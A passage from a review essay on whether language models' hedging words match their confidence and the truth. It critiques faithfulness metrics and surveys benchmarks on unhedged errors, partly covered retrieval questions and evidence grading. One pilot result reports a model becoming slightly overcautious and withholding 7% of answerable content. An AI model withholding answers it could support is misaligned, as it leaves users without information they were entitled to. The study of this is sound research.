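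Eikema and colleagues explain that the bin for an answer with several claims depends on the claims' average confidence. The marovine answer would share a bin with an answer whose four claims all have a confidence of 0.6. cMFG therefore corrects for differences in confidence between answers, but not between claims in the same answer.

Several papers treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence. In the 2024 paper, always answering decisively and answering at a random level of decisiveness both score 0.5. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* applies this score to any decisiveness "completely unrelated" to confidence, and Yona and colleagues' 2026 paper applies it to decisiveness that is independent of confidence. Eikema and colleagues call 0.5 the worst case for uncorrelated wording and say that a score of 0 means the wording is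 inverted relative to confidence.

These statements are wrong, as a short calculation that does not come from the papers shows. Take answers with one claim each, and let confidence be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every claim has the same decisiveness *d*, the average gap is [*d*² + (1 − *d*)²]/2, so

cMFG = 1 − [*d*² + (1 − *d*)²]/2 = 0.5 + *d* − *d*²

This is 0.5 for *d* = 1, as the papers report, and 0.75 for *d* = 0.5. The same kind of sum gives the other rows in this table.

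| How the model words its claims | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Decisiveness always equals confidence | 1.00 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A random number between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Always fully decisive | 0.50 |
| Exactly backwards (1 minus confidence) | 0.50 |
| As far from confidence as possible | 0.25 |

Random wording scores 0.5 if the model chooses between total certainty and total doubt with equal probability, but not if it picks any level in between. A model whose wording is exactly backwards, firm where it is guessing and doubtful where it is sure, scores the same as one that never hedges.

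In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues report that the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and conclude that wording and confidence are weakly aligned. They may well be right, but a model that added "it is possible" to every answer would score about 0.75. The models that Eikema and colleagues trained to hedge in words scored at most 0.80, only slightly higher. One has to look at the hedges as well as the score to tell whether a model hedges every answer the same way. Eikema and colleagues report that one of their models, which scored 0.78, called 34% of its answers "impossible" and fewer than 2% "certain", so it wasn't adding "it is possible" to every answer.

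cMFG has another weakness, which Gani and colleagues noticed. Some models never have low confidence, so their lower bins are empty. If empty bins count as zero, a perfectly faithful model whose confidence stays between 0.6 and 1 scores only 0.4. Their variant, cMFG*, puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and weights each bin by how much of the confidence scale it covers, using only the range where the model has answers.

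That solves the problem of empty bins but gives constant wording an even higher score. If a model's confidence ranges from 0.6 to 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 never differs from it by more than 0.2. By the same calculation as before, that model's cMFG* is 0.90, and a model that is always fully decisive gets 0.80. The score for uninformative wording now depends on the model's range of confidence, so a cMFG* of 0.78 could be good or bad. Researchers could fix this by reporting each model's score alongside the best score that constant wording would achieve on the same answers.

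Studies should also report a rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence, or an AUROC, within each answer. *MetaFaith*, by Liu and colleagues, reports rank correlations, and they lead to different conclusions from cMFG. With the best prompt for each dataset, Llama 3.3 70B had an average cMFG of 0.62, the joint highest of 16 models, but its correlation was −0.12, indistinguishable from zero. Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training had a cMFG of 0.53 and a correlation of 0.65. However, these correlations were calculated from averages over whole datasets. A model can hedge more on hard datasets and still not help readers judge the claims within a single answer.

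A rank correlation within an answer is undefined if every claim has the same decisiveness. If researchers drop those answers, they exclude the ones whose wording gives readers no way to tell which claims are better supported. AUROC avoids this problem because it counts ties as half. But four claims with decisiveness scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 could be ranked perfectly, and no reader would notice the differences. A study therefore needs to measure faithfulness to detect cases like this, as well as ranking to detect answers that hedge every claim equally.

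### Should wording follow the model's confidence or the truth?

The measures so far test faithfulness, meaning whether the wording matches the model's own confidence. The older goal is factual calibration, in which the stated confidence should match the share of such claims that are true. The two goals conflict when a model is confident and wrong. A model that repeats a false claim every time it is asked should state the claim flatly to be faithful, but hedge it to be factually calibrated.

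In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues make their best argument for comparing a model's wording with its confidence rather than with the truth. To match its wording to the truth, a model has to tell its true claims from its false ones, and hedges matter most where models are bad at this. If a model can't tell them apart at all, factual calibration forces it to hedge every claim equally, which makes the hedges useless. A model that matches its wording to its own confidence can still hedge the claims it is unsure of.

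The 2026 paper also simulates leaving out doubtful answers instead of hedging them. The simulated model was wrong 25% of the time, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. To get its errors down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. If the model hedges its doubtful answers instead, readers still get the correct ones and have some warning about the others.

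Faithful hedges also have a definite meaning for each claim. "I am confident" means that the model would probably say the same thing if asked again. Factual calibration holds only for groups of claims. Checking it also requires knowing which claims are true, and nobody knows that for claims like the one about marovine and the liver.

Another of their arguments is less convincing. They imagine a model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels and is sure of them, and they say that hedging those claims would misrepresent what the model believes. That is true, but someone who asks about marovine wants to know about marovine rather than what the model believes, so the hedge would serve them better.

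The main argument for scoring wording against the truth is that a model can be confidently wrong even when its wording faithfully matches its confidence. Eikema and colleagues, who train models to be faithful in this way, acknowledge this. When Zhang and colleagues had people check long answers, about a quarter of the errors were claims that the model seldom contradicted. Faithful wording would present almost all of those claims as near-certain. Scoring against the truth also avoids having to choose between confidence estimators that give different results.

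Matching wording to the truth doesn't have to lead to uniform hedging. Tao and colleagues compared the wording of short answers directly with whether the answers were correct. When they told Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to hedge if uncertain, the AUROC for predicting correctness from its wording rose from 0.62 to 0.82 on a set of hard factual questions, and its calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the AUROC may come from refusals, which they counted as zero confidence. GPT-5 barely improved, with its AUROC going from 0.50 to 0.53. Still, in at least one model, wording carried a good deal of information about truth.

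Scores that compare a model's wording with whether its answers are correct can also mislead. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on multiple-choice questions. Some small models had a surprisingly high AUROC, which measures how well their wording separated right answers from wrong ones. These models often did not follow the instructions, and the judge rated such answers as very uncertain. Many of those answers were wrong, so the high AUROC had little to do with the models' hedges.

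It is less clear how much the two goals conflict in practice. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues found mostly weak to moderate correlations between cMFG and two measures of factual calibration. They also report that SAR, a method that estimates uncertainty from the most relevant words in an answer, reduced cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.17. They take this as evidence that methods for factual calibration harm faithfulness, but the evidence is weak. In the table above, no wording can produce a value as low as 0.17, so empty bins may be responsible for part of the drop.

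Some researchers now aim for both calibration and faithfulness. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues reward a model during training mainly for matching its own confidence, but also for factual calibration and correct answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites finished answers and scores the results for calibration over many answers and faithfulness in each one.

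Comparing a claim's wording with the model's confidence is useful even to someone who cares only about truth, because it helps locate the fault when a false claim sounds certain. If the model's confidence is low, the wording left out a usable warning, so better wording could help. If its confidence is high, better wording alone can't help, and the model needs better knowledge or a source to check.

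Neither target covers the strength of the evidence. The sentence "Marovine probably shortens colds" can be both faithful and factually calibrated, yet omit that the evidence comes from a small trial.

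## Do models change their wording when their knowledge runs out?

Models hedge a little more often when they are wrong than when they are right, but most of their wrong answers contain no hedge. This is easiest to see in short answers, where there is only one claim to check.

### Wrong answers without a warning

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They were Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B from Google, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, Qwen3-Next from Alibaba and Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia. The researchers registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. Their instructions asked only for accurate and concise answers, so the models' hedging was unprompted. Two raters divided the answers between them and labelled each as hedged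 ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally") or assertive ("definitely"). Plain statements counted as qualified.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was a modest sign of error, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. But a reader who double-checked only the hedged answers would have missed 75.3% of the errors.

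The three labels distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56, about what the two hedging rates imply. If answers are classed only as hedged or not, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the rates, or 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111)/2 = 0.57. An AUROC of 0.75 would require the models to hedge wrong answers 50 percentage points more often than right ones.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question in a second version with its subject removed, so a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and the share of wrong answers rose from 39% to 52%. Their wording barely changed. They hedged 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions and 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 27 of 471 answers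 to incomplete questions named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. An answer like "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" would have shown the reader that the model might have assumed the wrong subject, without hedging the fact itself.

The 75.3% includes some answers with a weak hedge, because "likely" counts as qualified. The two raters disagreed a good deal about hedging in the sample they both scored, and agreed perfectly only after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. A more important limitation is that the researchers planned to repeat questions to check whether the answers were consistent, but didn't. The study therefore compares wording with truth, not with the model's confidence, and the model might repeat some of the unhedged errors every time.

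Nemotron 3 Super left the highest share of its wrong answers unhedged, 82.5%. Gemma 3 27B left 80.9% unhedged, while Gemma 4 31B, a newer model of similar size, left 60.8%. The drop between the Gemma models is an improvement only if Gemma 4 still stated its right answers plainly. The published results don't give each model's hedging rate on right answers, so Gemma 4 may simply hedge more overall.

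When models use hedges of different strengths, the more strongly hedged claims can be the less accurate ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that combines a supplied text with a model's own knowledge and marks claims from the model's knowledge with "as far as I know". The table shows how accurate those claims were for each wording the model chose.

| Wording | Qwen: share of answers | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: share of answers | Llama: accuracy |
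|---|---|---|---|---|
| "certainly", "I am confident" | 24% | 79.9% | 42% | 70.9% |
| "likely", "I believe" | 5% | 41.7% | 20% | 51.2% |
| "possibly", "not sure" | 4% | 28.3% | 10% | 30.0% |
| No such word | 67% | 58.7% | 29% | 61.1% |

These answers come from a system built to express doubt, so they don't show how the models write by default. For both models, plain statements had an accuracy between that of answers worded with "certainly" and answers worded with "likely". Qwen used plain statements for two thirds of its answers, so most of the time a reader couldn't tell from its wording whether an answer was closer to a "certainly" or a "likely".

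Asking a model how sure it is doesn't reliably help. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four open families, including Qwen3 and OLMo-3, reported higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Other studies have found stated confidence to be better than chance, as it was for Llama 3 8B's biographies, so the 2026 result probably depends on the questions. That result also concerns confidence given on request, which can differ from the wording a model chooses unprompted.

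The mismatch existed before chatbots. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with no chat training. The probabilities it gave to text differed clearly between real and invented history. Yet it used words such as "perhaps" no more often for questions outside its training data than for questions within it.

### Newer models decline more often

The latest models have improved at a closely related skill, declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of hard factual questions that penalises wrong guesses but not refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong gets 0. In the first round, in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. A later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at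 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 48.

Much of that gain seems to come from greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and scored 46. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 22% wrongly and did neither on the other 10%. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly two-thirds of the time. Other models decline to answer much more often. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed a Grok 4.20 model that gave a wrong answer in only 17% of such cases.

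Such scores don't show whether a wrong answer came with a hedge. Research on hallucination, the usual term for a model's false statements, often doesn't make this distinction either. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues then retested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detection methods flagged hedged answers more often than confident errors. A falling hallucination rate could therefore mean that a model answers more questions correctly, declines more of them or hedges more, and each change affects a reader of its unhedged answers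 differently.

### Do a model's hedges have a steady meaning?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. If it always wrote "perhaps" when its confidence was about 0.9, users could learn to read it that way.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this by measuring how often answers with each hedge were correct. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 times, so the phrase corresponded to 65% accuracy for that model and dataset. They did the same for every common hedge in seven models, most of them from 2024. When they applied these values to new questions, the average calibration error was 8 percentage points on the same dataset and 18 on other datasets. More accurate models used their hedges more consistently across datasets, though seven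 models is a small sample for identifying a trend.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* repeated the exercise in 2026 using model confidence instead of accuracy. It covered 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. The prompt told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, the researchers averaged the model's confidence across all the sentences that contained it. They treated sentences without a hedge as one more group. Within a dataset, these averages predicted the confidence behind new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error in both cases.

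However, the newest models' average confidence differs little from one hedge to another. The study measured this spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the averages divided by their mean. It was 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about what three hedges would have if the model's confidence averaged 0.88, 0.80 and 0.72 when it used them. Even a user who knew the average confidence behind each of this model's hedges would gain little from knowing it. Llama 3.1 8B had a wider spread, 0.29, but its hedges changed meaning the most between datasets.

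Larger models within a family were often both steadier and less expressive. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest tested, the error on other datasets fell from 0.26 to 0.13, and the spread shrank from 0.24 to 0.17. But GPT-5 had the same error on other datasets, 0.26, as GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in its family.

The spread may be narrow partly because the models are confident in nearly every sentence, which would make their average confidence high whichever hedge they use. The researchers reply that confidence within each task generally ranged from 0 to 1, but a range can be that wide even if almost all the values are close to 1.

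The finding that the order of the hedges varies between datasets is harder to dismiss. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with plain sentences included, but only 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Including plain sentences raised the correlation because they usually ranked near the top. These models separate hedging from not hedging fairly consistently, but a reader shouldn't infer much from the difference between "probably" and "possibly".

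### Hesitation in reasoning models

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" in the steps before their answer. Yona and colleagues (2026) cite work in which such models expressed their confidence better than other models. Gani and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested seven models on five sets of problems in mathematics, science, law and multi-step reasoning. The average rank correlation between a step's wording and the model's confidence in it was 0.45 when they estimated confidence from token probabilities, but only 0.21 with hidden states and 0.16 with resampling.

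The models' wording became less decisive on harder problems, but their accuracy fell much more. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63% of olympiad mathematics problems, and its steps had an average decisiveness of 0.83. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, it solved 6%, and its decisiveness was still 0.68. For QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped from 87% to 11% and decisiveness from 0.75 to 0.55.

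Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long reasoning texts. This training made the models sound far more hesitant, but their confidence did not fall to match. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.96 to 0.58. Its confidence stayed at about 0.92 when estimated using hidden states, and fell from 0.91 to 0.82 when estimated from token probabilities alone. With the hidden-state estimate, its score on cMFG*, the variant of cMFG that covers only the model's own range of confidence, fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

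Readers lost less than that drop suggests. The original model sounded almost completely certain all the time, which scores well on cMFG* when a model is usually confident. Training replaced that wording with hesitation that didn't match the model's confidence, and neither helps readers much in finding a weak step.

Different training can have the opposite effect. DeepSeek made its 8-billion-parameter model by training a Qwen3 8B base model on reasoning text from the full DeepSeek-R1. Compared with Alibaba's reasoning version of Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek's model sounded more certain and had lower token-level confidence, which narrowed the gap between how certain it sounded and its token-level confidence. Its cMFG* on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.79, against 0.55 for Alibaba's version.

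These results concern the reasoning, which users may never read, and the final answer could be worded quite differently. The other studies so far compare one answer with another, so they can't show whether wording changes between a well-supported claim and a doubtful one in the same reply.

### Known and unknown facts in one long answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test for that situation, *UNCLE*. Models choose what to write about in long answers, which makes their wording hard to compare. Asked to introduce *The Godfather*, one model might describe the plot and another the awards, so their hedges would fall on different claims. UNCLE therefore lists the details, called aspects, that each answer must include, such as the film's director, producer, release date and running time. The aspects and the correct answers come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The test has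 about 4,000 of these long-answer questions, on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each aspect also has its own short question, more than 20,000 in all, so that researchers can compare how a model words the same fact in long and short answers.

To test a model's knowledge, Yang and colleagues ask it each short question five times. If at least one of the five answers is correct, the aspect that the question covers counts as known; otherwise it counts as unknown. They then have the model write its long answer and instruct it to express uncertainty about any aspect it is unsure of. GPT-4o labels each aspect of the answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

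Suppose a model has to cover ten aspects of an invented film and knows six of them. It states five of those six correctly and expresses uncertainty about the sixth. Of the four aspects it doesn't know, it expresses uncertainty about one and gets the other three wrong. The table shows UNCLE's five scores for this answer, beside the range for the ten models in the study.

| Score | What it measures | Invented film | Ten models, long answers |
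|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Share of firmly stated aspects that are correct | 5/8 = 63% | 49–77% |
| Uncertain accuracy | Share of aspects marked as uncertain that are unknown | 1/2 = 50% | 8–58% |
| Known to correct rate | Share of known aspects stated correctly | 5/6 = 83% | 79–96% |
| Unknown to uncertain rate | Share of unknown aspects marked as uncertain | 1/4 = 25% | 0.8–6.0% |
| Expression accuracy | Share of all aspects handled in the right way | 6/10 = 60% | 41–75% |

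The fourth row matters most here. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Although they were prompted to express uncertainty, none did so for more than 6% of the aspects it didn't know. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 1%. Its expression accuracy was still 72%, because that score mostly reflects how much a model knows. A model that never hedged but correctly stated everything it knew would get a score exactly equal to the share of aspects it knew.

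Uncertain accuracy has a similar problem, which affects one of the paper's conclusions. Yang and colleagues write that open models express uncertainty more accurately than closed ones. The open models did score higher, but they also had more unknown aspects, so even randomly placed hedges would have scored higher. The paper's other scores imply that about 15% of the aspects were unknown to GPT-4, so random hedges would have had an uncertain accuracy of about 15%. GPT-4 scored 13.8%. Llama 3 8B scored 41.2%, compared with about 38% for random hedges. Llama 3 70B clearly beat chance, with 40% against about 23%, but it hedged on fewer than 1% of its unknown aspects.

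UNCLE classifies aspects by whether the model can produce the truth, so it doesn't test faithfulness. If a model gives the same wrong release date in all five tries, the date counts as unknown, and stating it plainly counts as a failure. If a model gives the right date once and four different wrong ones, a hedge would be sensible, but UNCLE treats the aspect as known and counts the hedge as a mistake. It isn't clear how many of the unmarked aspects were confident errors. But at least 94% of unknown aspects were unmarked, so confident errors could be the whole explanation only if the models were uncertain about very few unknown aspects.

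The test mixes known and unknown facts in the same answer, so it is much closer than the short-answer studies to what readers face. However, its scores combine aspects from all the answers, so a model could score well by hedging everything about obscure people and nothing about famous ones.

### The gap between short and long answers

Eight of the ten models marked more of their unknown aspects as uncertain in short answers than in long ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the reverse. With only the basic instruction, the gap hardly matters because no model marked more than 6% in either format. The gap grew when Yang and colleagues tried to improve the models. The table shows the share of unknown aspects that two small models marked as uncertain.

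| Method | Llama 3 8B, short | Llama 3 8B, long | Mistral 7B, short | Mistral 7B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.4% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Instruction and ten examples | 86.2% | 12.5% | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Training on short answers | 38.6% | 13.4% | 45.8% | 10.8% |
| Training on long answers | 71.3% | 40.7% | 58.1% | 37.8% |

The 86.2% is less impressive than it looks because, with the ten examples, Llama 3 8B had started to express doubt about almost everything. It gave correct short answers for only 23% of the aspects it knew, down from 89%, and its uncertain accuracy of 41% was close to the 38% that random hedging would give. In long answers it hedged far less often, but the hedges were better placed, with 64% of them falling on unknown aspects.

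This suggests why short answers are easier to change. A short answer has one claim, so a model can raise its score by hedging more in general. In a long answer, it has to state the director firmly, hedge the running time and state the language firmly. Training on short answers doesn't teach a model to switch like this, and the table shows that little of that training carried over to long answers. Training on long answers carried over well to short ones, but it lowered the share of known aspects that Llama 3 8B stated correctly in long answers from 82% to 58%.

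UNCLE seems to have no published results for newer models, so its figures describe models that are at least two years old. The improvement on AA-Omniscience suggests that current models would do better on UNCLE, but a model can learn to decline a whole question without learning to mark one doubtful part of an answer.

### Questions that the material only partly covers

Some evidence on newer models comes from tests in which a model answers from supplied documents. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a research competition, reports that Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored 0.77 or 0.78 when the documents answered the question in full, and between 0.61 and 0.65 when the documents answered only part of it. Only 47 questions were partly answerable, and each answer got a single score, so the lower scores could reflect invented details, missing details or something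 else. When the documents contained no answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that it didn't know for 79% of the questions.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026), a pilot study, used three-part questions and scored each part separately. The supplied material covered one, two or all of the parts. One question asked whether a visa applicant has to pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether the applicant's family is covered. In one version, the material stated that the surcharge is compulsory and that family members have the same entitlement as the applicant, but not what that entitlement is. A reader could easily conclude, without support from the material, that healthcare is free for everyone. Each of the five questions had six versions of the material, and Mohammadi ran each of the 30 resulting cases five times with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1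 8B, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

When the prompt only described the text as reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Both also added something unsupported to about a quarter of the parts that the material did cover. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it didn't cover. The rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama 3.1 8B became slightly too cautious and withheld 7% of the answers it could have given.

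So these models could tell what the supplied material didn't cover once they had a reason to check. That is easier than recognizing what they themselves don't know, because the material was a short text in the prompt and they only had to read it to see whether it mentioned free healthcare. The models in UNCLE also had an explicit instruction, but it barely helped them.

The errors that remained after the added sentence were harder to spot. Where the material stated that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, a model answered that "the score needed is 6.5". A student with a score of 6.0 could then give up on a programme that would have taken them. Similarly, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no". In both cases, the models dropped the word that limited the claim ("most" or "many") but didn't invent any facts.

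The measured rate of added or strengthened claims depends on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the models added or strengthened a claim in 2% and 8% of the covered parts. When Mohammadi scored the same answers with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures rose to 17% and 19%. Without the added sentence, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 54% of all parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B 44%, according to the first judge. The second judge's scores were 30% and 32%, so Claude Haiku 4.5's apparent lead disappeared. Mohammadi also labelled samples by hand without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with the two judges on 20 and 22 of 30 parts in the last round. Most of the disagreements were over whether an answer had strengthened the material. One person wrote all 30 cases and the scoring rules, and both judges come from the same company, so the exact rates aren't very reliable. The fall from 71%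 and 90% to almost nothing is too large for these problems to explain.

The pilot's figures of 71% and 90% show how often the models filled a gap in the material, not how sure they sounded when they did. Its rules count any claim that goes beyond the material as unsupported, even if the claim is true or hedged, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on X." A model that began each addition with "the material doesn't cover this, but I believe" would have scored just as badly, although its readers would have known which sentences to check.

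## Do models distinguish well-established findings from weakly studied ones?

A model's wording can match its confidence in a claim without showing that the evidence is weak, as with the single small trial of marovine for colds. To test whether models distinguish weakly studied claims from well-established ones, researchers need claims whose evidence experts have already graded. Medicine and climate science have large collections of such claims.

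### How experts grade evidence

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, uses a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of each finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Findings from randomised trials start at high, and those from observational studies start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems in any of five areas. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), which adapts GRADE to machine learning research, lists these as risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and reporting bias. The cold trial would be rated down for imprecision because it had only 40 participants, and the liver result for indirectness because it comes from mice rather than people.

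One review can give its findings different certainty grades. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the results of a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. Two doses of the vaccine Shanchol reduced cases by 37% at one year (high certainty), 64% at two years (moderate certainty) and 80% at five years (high certainty). The five-year result came from a single trial with 54,519 participants, while the two-year result combined two trials. So a reader can't work out the grade from the size of the effect or the number of trials.

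The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening and other preventive care, grades services by letter. A and B recommend a service, C advises offering it selectively, D advises against it, and I means the evidence is insufficient. In 2021 the panel gave colorectal cancer screening an A for people aged 50 to 75, a B for those aged 45 to 49 and a C for those aged 76 to 85. The letters combine the certainty of the evidence with the size of the benefit. A C means the panel is at least moderately certain that the benefit is small, not that it has weak evidence of a large one.

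The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) puts a confidence level after many of the statements in its reports. *ClimateX* (2023) explains that the five levels, from very low to very high, depend on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how far experts agree. One sentence in the 2021 report gives different confidence levels to two well-supported claims. It assigns high confidence to the claim that carbon dioxide concentrations in 2019 were the highest in at least 2 million years, and very high confidence to the claim that methane and nitrous oxide concentrations were the highest in at least 800,000 years.

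### Evidence grades in a model's hidden states

In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested whether 22 open-weight models could tell strong clinical evidence from weak. The models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, including six adapted to medicine and four trained for reasoning. Of the 45,134 clinical claims in the study, 20,611 had a grade, which Tayebi Arasteh converted to a common scale of high, moderate, low and very low.

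Each model processed one claim at a time, and a linear probe predicted the claim's grade from the model's hidden state at the claim's last token. The probe beat chance for every model, with a median AUROC of 71.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, where 50 is chance.

The models' stated grades were much less informative. When the prompt asked them to choose one of four grades, the median model was right 22.2% of the time, or 21.8% with eight examples in the prompt. Random choice would give 25%. The rank correlation between stated and correct grades was −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them, compared with 0.34 for the probe. Six models gave no usable grades without examples, so the first of these figures excludes them.

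Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal of evidence strength that they don't express. But the study's own checks show that the signal consists mostly of vocabulary:

| What the classifier used to predict the grade | AUROC (chance is 50) |
|---|---|
| Counts of words and letter strings in the claim | 78.9 |
| Hidden states | 71.8 |
| Hidden states, within a single source of claims | 59.9 |
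| Hidden states, on clinical topics absent from training | 58.0 |
| Hidden states, on a grading framework absent from training | 52.0 |

Word counts predicted the claims' evidence grades better than the hidden states of any of the 22 models, and adding the hidden states to the word counts did not improve the predictions for any model. The claims came from sources that differ in style and typical grade, so a classifier can get many grades right by recognising the source. On new topics, the AUROC ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. According to Tayebi Arasteh, the highest values occurred where all of a topic's claims came from one source. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the best results, which would be surprising if the probe were measuring an understanding of evidence.

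The fall to 52.0 on a new framework is harder to interpret because the frameworks measure different things. It doesn't support the idea that models represent evidence strength in a general way, but it doesn't rule it out either. The study counts a C grade from the Preventive Services Task Force as "low" and a D as "very low", although both grades require at least moderate certainty. Even a perfect judge of evidence would have trouble applying one framework's scale to another.

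The stated grades have a similar problem. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of randomised trials. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by an automatic score for risk of bias, then called the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. To state the "correct" grade, a model would have had to guess from one sentence how a trial ranked against thousands of others, which a medical expert would probably fail to do too.

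The comparison with 25% also makes the probe look better than it is. A program that always answered "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time, because that was the share of test claims with that grade, while the probe's median was 47.0%. The AUROC and the rank correlation are better evidence that the probe detected something, because a constant answer would have an AUROC of 50 and no rank correlation.

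Tayebi Arasteh also reports that evidence strength and truth are separate in the hidden states. In a set of claims balanced so that grade and truth were unrelated, the direction that predicted the grade predicted truth no better than chance. But the probe identified the grade in that set almost perfectly, with a score of 99.9. The strongly and weakly graded claims came from different sources, so the probe had probably learned to recognise their style. In another test, Tayebi Arasteh pushed the hidden states of six models along the grade direction while the models were writing. This changed the models' stated certainty no more than a push in a random direction did.

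A probe that only had to separate the two weaker grades from the two stronger ones had an AUROC of 69.2, which could still help a clinician decide what to check first. A simple text classifier would do about as well without access to a model's hidden states.

The models in the study rated isolated sentences that other people had written, so it doesn't test how models word their own answers. They never had to describe a large trial and a small one in the same reply. The study also leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude, and Tayebi Arasteh notes that better prompts or light training might lead even the tested models to give more accurate grades.

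### Guessing the rating in climate reports

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested larger commercial models, all now at least a year old. They hid the confidence level of 300 IPCC statements and asked the models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time and GPT-4o 44.0%, while three college-educated people who weren't climate experts averaged 36.2%. A language model with only 355 million parameters, trained on other statements from the same reports, reached 53.7%. As in the clinical study, much of the usable information seems to be in the statements' wording.

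With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that access to evidence matters more than longer reasoning, since longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident. But the public IPCC reports print the answer right after each statement, so the search may simply have found it.

The models tended to rate low- and medium-confidence statements too highly. Poor guessing alone would produce some of this error, since there is more room for error above a low rating than below it. But for most models, the average rating across all statements was also too high. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average was 0.07 too high for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 too high for Llama 3 70B.

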